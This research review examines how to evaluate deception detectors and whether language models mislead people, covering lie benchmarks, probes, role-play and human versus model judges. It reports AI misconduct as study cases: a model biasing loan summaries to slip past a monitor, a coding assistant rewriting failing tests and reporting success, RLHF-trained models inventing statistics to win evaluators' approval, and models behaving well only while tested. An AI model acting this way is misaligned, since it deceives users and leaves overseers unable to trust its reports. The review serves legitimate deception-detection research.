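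Poor detection is hard to interpret if the labels may be wrong. Suppose training makes a model say the sky is green whenever a trigger appears. Liars' Bench counts this as a lie if the model believes in any context that the sky is blue. Cooney and colleagues count it as a lie only if the model knows the statement is false at the time. The model might instead have learned that the trigger changes the right answer, or it might produce "green" without anything like a belief about the sky. Some of the trigger-trained models that Asad and colleagues questioned reported high belief in their false answers.

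### Reflexes, characters and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons why an apparent example may be something else.

A habit learned in training can look like a deliberate strategy. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, and the monitor did not catch the bias. The model may have worked out how to fool the monitor, or it may only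 have picked up a habit of using harsher words about some applicants.

Telling an intent to deceive from a learned habit requires changing the situation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give the example of a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden, while its owner thinks it needs the toilet. If the dog whines just as much at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a habit. One could tell the loan model that the monitor is switched off and see whether its summaries change.

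A model playing a deceptive character may not be deceiving anyone. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but began its reply with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would label the reply a lie, but it reads like a scene from a thriller. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out, falsehoods in fiction and role-play aren't lies.

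Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would get in real use. The larger, newer models mostly answered no, and all but one model rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Because that question could have aroused suspicion, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person behind each prompt. It often guessed AI safety researcher for MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. These results make role-play a serious alternative explanation, but they don't prove that the answers were innocent, since a model could suspect a test and still try to mislead the tester.

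A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, ordinary questioning rarely got it to say otherwise, but telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop a MASK character. Gemini was also less persistent when the instruction was "Pretend you are Qwen". The researchers conclude that the original prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

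Such a conclusion can be hard to confirm because, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda acknowledge, questioning is least reliable when a model is sustaining a lie. One then has to infer the model's belief from its behaviour in other contexts. MASK's neutral questions have the same weakness, because they show what the model says when nothing is at stake. The label assumes that the model still holds that belief when the prompt changes.

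### Labelling falsehood instead of intent

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda see some promise in labelling known falsehoods, as Liars' Bench does, because known falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception. But a labeller still has to decide whether a false statement was a reflex, whether a character's words count as lying, and whether the prompt changed what the model believed.

They also suggest that a detector of known falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. This seems too optimistic, because a model can mislead with true statements, as Qwen3-32B planned to do when it played the counterfeit seller. A falsehood detector would have nothing to detect until a customer asked whether the item was genuine and the model lied.

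Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist who said that the Moon landing was filmed in Hollywood. They chose to count a statement made in character as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They did so because a user receives the same false information whatever caused it. This gives clear labels, but the same rule would also count an actor's lines as lies when they contradict what the actor says offstage.

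Their results also show that a lie detector's score can mislead when the true and false answers follow different prompts. They tested probes, simple classifiers used to detect lies from a model's activations. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe designed by Cooney and colleagues had an AUC of 0.90 when the true answers followed an assistant prompt and the false ones a character prompt. Its AUC fell to 0.33 when both followed the same character prompt.

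Many probes seemed to have learned to detect disobedience. In one test, a prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared the answers "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the existing probes had an AUC below 0.5 on such pairs, so they tended to score the false answer as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included true answers which broke instructions, and it reached an AUC of 0.98 on the characters' answers under a shared prompt. Better-designed labels clearly help, but they still record a departure from the assistant's usual view without recording the reason for it.

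### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can show whether a false answer was meant to deceive when the answer alone doesn't. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to believe that its user was female and to hide this. When asked about the user's gender, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user it had no information about their gender.

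Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think that labels based on a model's statements in its reasoning that it intends to deceive are sound for the models they considered in 2025. But a labeller who relies on the reasoning will mark a case honest when the model deceives without writing down its intent, and a detector could then score well just by picking up words about deceiving. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and a model playing a villain might write villainous thoughts as part of the role.

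Cooney and colleagues' results show how this can inflate a detector's score. They had GPT-5.5 Pro read the reasoning and answers of 13 models trained to lie, and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. It scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. But the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the model's hidden belief, so they had in effect selected lies that a reader of the reasoning could catch.

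This source of labels may also be getting worse. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

### Training models to deceive

If researchers could give a model a known belief and train it to deny that belief, they would have something like an author label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that this avoids the problem. Training shapes what a model says, but researchers still have to check whether it also shaped what the model believes. They can't check by asking the model if they have also trained it to hide the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest choosing beliefs that affect the model's behaviour in other ways.

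Cooney and colleagues followed this approach. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour and how to deny it, and had a model answer about 2,000 questions while following them. Another model lightly edited the answers, and the researchers then trained the original model on the edited answers without the instructions. The trained model had learned the behaviour without being told about it in the prompt.

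The researchers checked the belief about gender by giving the models new tasks in which it mattered. French, for example, often marks the speaker's gender. When translating "I went to the bakery", the model that took its user to be female wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form, although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The better of two versions used the gender it had learned in 78% of cases, and the other in 60%. The comparable model from Liars' Bench did so in 49%. Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks can be done without using the user's gender.

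This is better evidence of a belief than a contradiction between two answers, and it partly answers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's objection. But, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases in which the lie is detectable in some way. Even so, three detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had merely been told to lie.

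Evidence that a model believes one thing and says another also doesn't show that it has a strategy to deceive. These models deny knowing the user's gender because researchers trained them to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* compares such cases to a person reading out a misleading script, where the listener may be deceived but the plan came from whoever wrote the script.

### Cases from real use

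Outside the laboratory, models increasingly act as well as talk, and their actions can contradict what they say. Suppose a coding assistant rewrites a failing test so that it passes, then reports that the program works. Anyone can see the edit, and nobody had to invent a fictional scenario to elicit it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda agree that this is useful evidence but expect such cases to be at least as hard to label. Training may have rewarded the assistant for passing tests by any means, leaving it with a habit of editing them and reporting success. They also thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 didn't deceive strategically in natural settings at all. That may be out of date. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, as an example of models manipulating real people to advance their objectives. But calling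 any such incident strategic still requires ruling out simpler explanations.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that make false statements because of censorship, so researchers don't have to train models to say false things. Two techniques for drawing out honest answers worked well even on the most capable of these models, which suggests the models had the information all along. But the results don't show whether a given denial was an attempt to mislead the user or an automatic response to the topic learned in training.

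### Defining deception by behaviour

Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by defining deception through what a system reliably does. A single false answer would prove little, but a pattern of false answers that appears when it pays, and when there is someone to mislead, would matter whatever was happening inside the model. *AI Deception* proposes three observable signs that a falsehood is strategic rather than an error:

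- The system produces it more often when it benefits the system more.
- It recurs reliably in similar situations.
- It changes what recipients believe and do, to the system's advantage.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has product notes showing that a kettle was recalled. Researchers run thousands of conversations, varying whether the chatbot earns a commission and whether the customer already knows about the recall. They then count how often it denies the recall:

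| | Commission | No commission |
|---|---|---|
| Customer doesn't know | 40% | 10% |
| Customer already knows | 12% | 10% |

Ignorance can't explain this pattern, because the chatbot has the same notes in all four cases. A simple habit of sounding positive when there is a commission can't explain it either, because that would raise denials in both the top and bottom rows. If customers who heard the denial also bought more kettles than those who heard the truth, the chatbot would show all three signs.

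Such tests also address an objection based on single outputs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a hypothetical machine in which one coin flip determines whether it trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits it. A quarter of the time, it trades and says it won't admit it, which looks deceitful although nothing in the machine aims to mislead. Repeated trials would reveal the coin flips, because the machine refuses to admit trading half the time, whether or not it trades.

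Defenders of this approach can add that beliefs are less separate from behaviour than the dispute suggests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda themselves say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* similarly treats accepting a claim as acting as though it were true. On that reading, the model that wrote "allée" and denied knowing the user's gender did accept that the user was female, and researchers can say so without settling whether machines have minds.

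This is a good reason not to delay testing until there is a theory of machine belief. The kettle results would support the claim that the chatbot misleads customers more when it is paid to. The shop could also use them to compare two versions of the chatbot, or to decide whether to withdraw it. Researchers could measure the harm to customers directly, for example with belief misalignment. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that sycophancy can be measured and reduced in this way. They call purely behavioural tests possibly promising, though not strictly a way of detecting deception.

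The definition in *AI Deception* still depends partly on belief, because it requires the recipient's belief to differ from the system's own. The kettle test meets this condition by putting the fact in the chatbot's notes. When a model relies on what it learned in training, researchers must again ask what it believes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likewise reserves the word "deception" for systems that mislead others while privately representing the facts accurately. It advises caution with such words where experiments can't establish both conditions.

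A pattern across thousands of conversations also isn't enough to label any one of them. The chatbot denied the recall in 10% of conversations even without a commission or an uninformed customer, so some of the denials in the 40% group may have been ordinary errors. The pattern also covers only the conditions that someone tested. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda worry most about a model that recognises tests and behaves well until they are over. A chatbot that denied no recalls in 10,000 test conversations might be honest or might have recognised the tests.

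## How should human judgement be used to test whether model text misleads?

Researchers can test whether a model's text misleads people by asking readers what they believe about the facts after reading it and comparing their answers with the truth. Asking readers whether the text seems deceptive only measures their suspicion, and they can be less suspicious of misleading text than of accurate text.

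### Suspicion of an AI player

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games of Diplomacy. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero, Meta's AI system for playing Diplomacy, played the remaining countries. The players knew that some opponents were a computer, but not which ones. As in the original human games, they labelled every message they sent or received.

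Cicero didn't label its messages, so the researchers compared its promises with its moves. A program picked out messages in which a player committed to a particular move, then checked whether that move was among the player's final orders. If it wasn't, the program recorded a broken commitment.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Marked as lies by the receiver | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
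| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | Not applicable | 1.2% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke commitments about half as often. They also judged each other poorly, catching five of the 45 messages between people that the senders had marked as lies and flagging 157 others.

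But a player can break a commitment without having lied. Germany might agree with England to move into Sweden, then see a French threat and defend Denmark instead without telling England. The researchers count this as deception because England ends up with a false belief, but Germany may have meant what it said. A player can also enter the wrong order by mistake.

Someone can also lie without breaking a commitment the program could detect. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero by agreeing to a general alliance, which involved no particular move. In their later study of the original human games, Wongkamjan and colleagues classed only 286 of the 842 lies as about moves. The program also missed 29% of the real broken commitments in a sample of messages, and only 51% of the ones it reported were real.

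Cicero may therefore have misled people in ways the program missed, and these figures don't prove it was more honest than the human players. But they show that frequent suspicion is poor evidence of frequent lying. By the end of a game, players could usually tell which opponents were Cicero, and it won 20 of the 24 games. They may have distrusted it partly because it was a machine, or because it was beating them.

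### Measuring what a listener believes

To compare belief misalignment with other measures of deception, Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four settings. A seller invited a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two negotiators divided up some books, hats and balls. The researchers then calculated five scores for each conversation:

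- **Deception count** = the share of the speaker's messages that a judge model calls deceptive.
- **Deception rating** = the judge model's average rating of how deceptive the messages are, from 1 to 5.
- **Falsehood count** = the share of messages that the judge model says contain false information.
- **Deceptive regret** = the total change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction ÷ the number of messages from the speaker.
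- **Belief misalignment**, as described earlier = the increase in the listener's distance from the facts ÷ the number of messages from the speaker.

Suppose a seller sends a buyer two messages about a small house on a noisy road. In one, the seller says the house has a garage. In the other, the seller invites the buyer to picture a big family enjoying peaceful evenings there.

| Feature | Fact | Buyer's belief before | Buyer's belief after |
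|---|---|---|---|
| Has a garage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is large | No | No | Yes |
| Is in a quiet area | No | No | Yes |
| **Wrong beliefs** | | **1** | **2** |

Belief misalignment is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If both messages had been only about the garage, the buyer would have ended with no wrong beliefs, and the score would have been (0 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.5.

The other scores can miss this difference. The falsehood count could be zero for both sellers, since neither states anything false. Deceptive regret counts any change of belief, so it would be positive for both the misleading seller (1.5) and the honest one (0.5). In one of the study's conversations, a seller who told the truth about every feature got a deceptive regret of 2, which is high for that setting, and a belief misalignment of −0.67.

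The researchers then asked 20 people to rate how deceptive some of the conversations were, from 1 to 5. They used 15 conversations from each setting, 60 in all, and correlated each score with the ratings:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.74 |
| Deception count | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | 0.58 |

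Belief misalignment correlated best with people's ratings of deceptiveness, but its lead is uncertain. If each conversation counts once, a correlation of 0.79 from 60 conversations could plausibly be anywhere between 0.67 and 0.87. It is a little odd that a model's ratings of deceptiveness matched people's ratings worst. This may be because the model rated messages one at a time, while people rated whole conversations.

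### Whose beliefs does the score measure?

The buyer in these conversations was a language model, and the score relies on a model's estimate of what that buyer believed after each message. A human buyer might notice that the seller never called the house quiet, or might draw a false conclusion that the model's estimate missed. The correlation with human ratings doesn't show whether the score matches what human buyers would believe, because the raters judged the speaker and didn't report their own beliefs about the house.

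It also matters whether the raters saw the facts. The judge model was always given them, but Abdulhai and colleagues don't say whether the human raters were. If they were, they could compare the seller's claims with the facts, which is much the same task as the model's. Otherwise they could only go by how the seller sounded, and their ratings would be another measure of suspicion.

A good measure of deception should usually rise when researchers tell a model to lie. In the house setting, that instruction raised the score above its default for only three of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for four. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest.

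The researchers suggest that the lower scores arose because safety training made some models resist the instruction. The lies may also have been too clumsy for the buyer to believe, in which case a low score is correct, because the score measures the effect on the buyer. The high score under the instruction to be honest is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that models added too many caveats, but the score may also reflect mistakes by the model that estimates beliefs.

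The published averages are also easy to misread. Raw scores in the house setting mostly ran from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If they simply stretched the range evenly, a conversation that left the buyer no better or worse informed would score about 0.67. The average for this setting was lower, at 0.42, which would mean that buyers typically ended up closer to the facts, even though the researchers describe such averages as showing substantial deception.

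Researchers using this method could measure human readers' beliefs instead of estimating them. They would ask people what they believe about each feature of the house, show them the seller's messages but not the facts, and ask again. The questions would need to cover features that the seller never mentions, because a seller can mislead by omission. A second group would read an accurate description instead. Some people misread even accurate text, so the difference between the two groups is the fair measure of how misleading the seller was.

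### Training on approval

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a model to lower its belief misalignment in the house setting. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. But they measured the improvement with the same score they had trained on, so the model may partly have learned to lower the score instead of informing the buyer.

Something similar can happen when developers train a model to win human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models of the time. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on human preferences described earlier.) One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes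 to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

The researchers trained the models to score well with automatic stand-ins for human evaluators. For the reading task, one stand-in imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and another imitated chatbot users' general preferences. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests.

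Training made the models barely more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points. The researchers then looked at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
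| Reading, general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

In the first of these cases, evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time overall, more often than if they had guessed at random.

Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't seem to explain the result. Most evaluators got worse, so a few gullible people can't account for it either. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the imperfect reward rather than training itself.

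The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. One program by the trained coding model passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

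The experiment measured whether evaluators were misled, regardless of what the model intended. The size of the effect depends on the test conditions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people couldn't read in the three minutes allowed, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Someone with more time might catch more errors, although many chatbot users don't check the answers at all.

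### Later evidence on training

Two studies from 2025 add evidence, but neither repeated the test of human evaluators. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised belief misalignment in the house setting and lowered it in the nutrition and charity settings, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B as a shopping assistant before and after training it for immediate user satisfaction. Customers asked for a product with a certain feature and could see only the prices, while the assistant could also see the specifications. When the cheapest product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before this training and 68% of the time afterwards. When the assistant couldn't tell from the specifications whether the product had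 the feature, the rate rose from 21% to 85%.

The researchers also asked the model directly whether the product had the feature. They conclude that training had not so much confused the model about the facts as made it less committed to reporting them. They express this with a score named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth:

- **Bullshit Index** = 1 − the size of the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and whether it asserts the statement, ignoring the correlation's sign.

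The index is 0 for a model that always asserts what it believes, and also for one that always asserts the opposite, because in both cases the claims depend on the beliefs. It is 1 for a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by about 0.29. This is evidence that the model's claims became less closely tied to its own answers, but not evidence of what it was trying to do in any one reply.

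### Checking a model judge against people

Having people read thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge and check it against people on a small sample. Liang and colleagues had the model o3-mini look for four kinds of language in assistants' replies. These were empty rhetoric, paltering, weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "many experts say") and unverified claims. To check it, they recruited 1,200 people to judge 30 replies. Ten people judged each reply for each kind of language, and the researchers compared their majority verdict with the model's:

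| Kind of language | Agreement among people (alpha) | Model matches the majority | Match corrected for chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% | 0.21 |

People hardly agreed with one another about weasel words. With an alpha of 0.03, the average verdicts of two separate panels of ten would correlate at only about 0.24, so the majority verdict depended largely on who was on the panel. The model's 83% match looks better than it is, because one verdict was much more common than the other.

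Paltering may have been nearly impossible for participants to detect. They saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, although in some scenarios the assistant had information that the user lacked. A participant couldn't tell that a fund's "strong returns" came with high risks unless the reply mentioned the risks.

Liang and colleagues point out that the model matched people perfectly on replies where at least 80% of them agreed with each other. These are probably the easiest cases, and the researchers don't report how many of the 30 replies met that threshold. In a second study, they showed 300 people the model's verdicts and reasoning, and individuals agreed with the model 89–96% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably influenced participants. Participants found the model's explanations acceptable, but they might also have accepted a well-argued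 explanation for the opposite verdict.

When researchers check a model judge only against people's impressions, they validate it as a predictor of those impressions. Suppose 30 of 100 replies are misleading. Readers flag 20 replies, but only 10 of those are misleading. One model judge copies the readers exactly, and another identifies all 30 misleading replies without a single false alarm:

| | Copies the readers | Makes no mistakes |
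|---|---|---|
| Agreement with readers | 100% | 70% |
| Misleading replies caught | 33% | 100% |
| Honest replies flagged | 14% | 0% |

A researcher who had only the readers' labels would choose the first judge. So when a model matches people on 70% of replies, as o3-mini did for paltering, either the model or the people could be wrong on the other 30%.

One remedy is to ask the judge a narrower question. In the shopping study, a model judge only had to report what the assistant had said about a feature, and the specifications then determined whether the claim was true. People can check such a report much more reliably than they can judge whether a reply is paltering.

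### Correcting for imperfect readers

Sometimes readers' flags are all that researchers have. They can still estimate how many messages are deceptive if they know how often such readers catch lies and how often they accuse honest authors. The flagged messages are a mixture of caught lies and false alarms:

- **Flagged rate** = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Rearranging this gives the correction:

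- **True rate** = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate).

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the two Diplomacy games examined earlier, receivers flagged 6.7% of messages, with a recall of 20.3% and a false alarm rate of 5.5%. The estimated share of deceptive messages is (6.7 − 5.5) ÷ (20.3 − 5.5), or about 8%. This matches the share that senders labelled deceptive, as it must when all the figures come from the same messages.

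In a new set of messages, researchers would have to borrow the recall and false alarm rate from somewhere else, and small errors in them matter a great deal:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated share of lies |
|---|---|
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 8% |
| 6.7% | 0% |

A false alarm rate above 6.7% would make the estimated number of lies negative. The estimate is this sensitive because the players flagged lies only about 15 percentage points more often than truths, so any error in the flagged rate becomes nearly seven times as large in the estimated share of lies. Even if the recall and false alarm rate were known exactly, chance variation in 2,475 messages would leave that share anywhere from roughly 2% to 15%. The same variation would matter much less with readers who caught 80% of lies and flagged 5% of truths.

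If the borrowed rates are wrong, they can give an impossible estimate, as they did for the Cicero games. When people judged each other in those games, their recall was about 11% and their false alarm rate about 7%. People flagged 14.4% of Cicero's messages, so these rates imply that about 180% of its messages were lies. The recall figure comes from only five caught lies, but even with the 20.3% recall from the original games, the estimate is that more than half of Cicero's messages were lies. It is more likely that people were quicker to suspect Cicero than each other, so their false alarm rate was higher.

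Readers' recall can also change from one model to the next. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators rejected 59% of the wrong answers on the reading task before the model was trained on ratings of similar arguments, but only 35% afterwards. Anyone who applied the old figure to the new model would have badly underestimated its errors. Researchers therefore need to measure readers' recall and false alarms again for each new model, on a sample of its text that they have checked against the facts.

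Planting known falsehoods among the messages takes less work, but people may find them easier or harder to spot than the model's own. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector. A method that almost perfectly identified bad programs written by a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

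The correction also requires a known answer for at least some messages. Researchers can usually get one for whether a statement is true, or for what readers believe, but not for what a model intended. Reports on misleading models should therefore make clear which of the following claims they are testing:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The text seems deceptive | Ratings from the kind of people the claim is about, who see only what such readers would normally see | Whether the text is false or misleads anyone |
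| The text misleads readers | Readers' beliefs about checkable facts before and after reading, compared with those of people who read an accurate version | Whether the model had the right information, and why it wrote what it did |
| The text contradicts the model's own answer | Consistent answers to neutral questions about the same fact, as in MASK | Whether anyone believed the text, and whether the model's belief changed with the prompt |
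| The text is meant to deceive | Evidence that the model had the right information, and comparison tests in which the falsehood appears mainly when it pays and someone could be fooled, with habit, role-play and changed beliefs ruled out | Whether any single message in the pattern was an ordinary error |
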